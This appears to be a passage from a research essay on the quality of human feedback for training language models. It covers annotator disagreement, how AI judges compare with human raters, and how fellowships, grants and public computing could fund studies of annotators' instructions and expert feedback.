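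Outsiders can study the remaining questions without waiting for a company, because the necessary data is already public. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, for example, contains many answers that at least ten people judged. According to Zhang and colleagues, 44% of the annotations also include a written explanation, which can help distinguish a difference in values from a mistake.

One such question is whether recorded disagreements reflect real preferences. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They don't establish whether removing these annotators produces a better reward model. Training a reward model on each version of the data and comparing the two could answer that.

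### Do the remaining questions matter?

Researchers may have neglected some of these questions because the answers would change little. In support of this view, Kaufmann and colleagues report that when OpenAI trained a model to summarise text, leaving out the judgements annotators were least confident in generally didn't improve the reward model. If many doubtful labels do little harm in a large dataset, labels from tired annotators may do little harm too.

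That finding is less reassuring about instructions or strain that shift many annotators' judgments in the same direction. The Skywork result also suggests that careful annotation is worthwhile. It makes sense to run a cheap test first. If two very different sets of instructions produced almost identical small models, there would be less reason to ask a company for a larger experiment.

A stronger objection is that developers now rely less on human comparisons and more on AI judges and automatically checked tasks. They therefore need fewer human labels, and it may matter less that old comparisons go out of date. But Wang and colleagues developed their feedback system partly because many methods that depend on checkable answers don't extend to open-ended tasks.

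AI judges also depend on people, who, as Casper and colleagues note, write the judges' instructions and made the data they learned from. In the experiments they cite, AI and human judgements disagreed up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. Those models are old, but newer ones have similar problems. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant in *PRISM-X*. It ranked the four chatbots in roughly the same order as people, but predicted individual choices poorly and talked about different subjects.

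In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers had a model improve its answers once with a user's feedback and once without it. The answers written without feedback fixed fewer of the targeted problems, yet an AI judge preferred them in most settings. This may be because fixing one problem made other parts of an answer worse. Still, a developer who relied only on that judge could reject changes that users had asked for.

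Human judgement still matters when someone writes an AI judge's instructions, checks its decisions or evaluates work that no program can score. Fewer people may do this, but each decision can affect far more training data. If an expert writes a mistaken instruction and an AI judge applies it a million times, averaging the results won't remove the mistake. Questions about instructions and expert feedback therefore become more important, even as the total number of human comparisons falls.

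### What fellowships suggest about time and compute

Research fellowships offer a rough way to separate the effects of time and compute, because they are about as short as a thesis but often come with more computing power and mentors from companies. The main phase of MATS, the fellowship programme whose researchers worked on the study of simulated approval, has lasted about 10 to 12 weeks, and some fellows have continued for another six months. When Anthropic announced a fellowship in December 2024, it planned six months of full-time work, a stipend of $2,100 a week and about $10,000 a month for each fellow's research costs.

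At 30 cents each, a month of that research budget would buy about 33,000 comparisons. If the programme allowed the money to go to participants, a fellow could afford a study of annotators' instructions that would be hard to fund from many thesis budgets. Six months would be enough time to revise the instructions after a pilot, but not to find out how the data's usefulness changed over two years.

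No programme seems to publish how many of its projects recruit people. Of the two fellowship-supported projects already described, one paid human judges (Khan and colleagues) and the other simulated its users despite having a computing cluster (Williams and colleagues). A doctoral student led Khan's project, so the fellowship's short length didn't determine what the project could do.

Extra compute evidently doesn't lead every team to recruit participants, and a short fellowship doesn't always prevent recruitment. Two projects can't show how strongly either factor affects recruitment. A better comparison would count how many theses and how many fellowship projects recruited participants, using projects with the same supervisor and similar deadlines.

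### Grants, model access and public computing

Larger grants can pay for both people and time. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million for outside research on supervising very capable AI systems, with grants of $100,000 to $2 million. It also offered graduate students one-year fellowships worth $150,000, half of it for computing and other research costs. The smallest grant would have paid for about 1,000 hours of expert judgement at $100 an hour. That would be enough to start a study of how experts should review day-long tasks, although training a model on the results would cost more.

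The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project comes closer to covering the gaps described here. When it launched in July 2025, it had £15 million, offered individual projects up to £1 million and could add cloud computing from Amazon. Its research agenda includes cognitive science, specifically the systematic errors people make when they judge a model's outputs, so applicants could propose work on fatigue, instructions or expert feedback. This doesn't guarantee good projects on these subjects, and the programme's overall budget doesn't show how much money goes to them.

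Companies also give researchers access to their models. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits, enough to generate answers for many small studies. But researchers can't use credits to find out how a model's annotators worked or to retrain the model under different conditions. The company would have to run the experiment for them or share part of its training process.

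Public computing is more useful for testing richer feedback on larger open models. The United States began piloting its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in 2024, with a planned capacity of about 3.8 billion billion operations per second. Under the original proposal, a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for resources such as computing and data. Demand could still exceed supply. By 2023, Canada's national research computing platform, which also serves other sciences, was meeting only about 20% of recent demand for graphics processors.

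One per cent of the proposed American resource budget would provide $22.5 million to pay participants, enough for 75 million simple comparisons at AlpacaFarm's rate or 225,000 hours of expert work at $100 an hour. Even a much smaller fund, combined with the computing, would let researchers test instructions and expert feedback on models larger than most universities can train.
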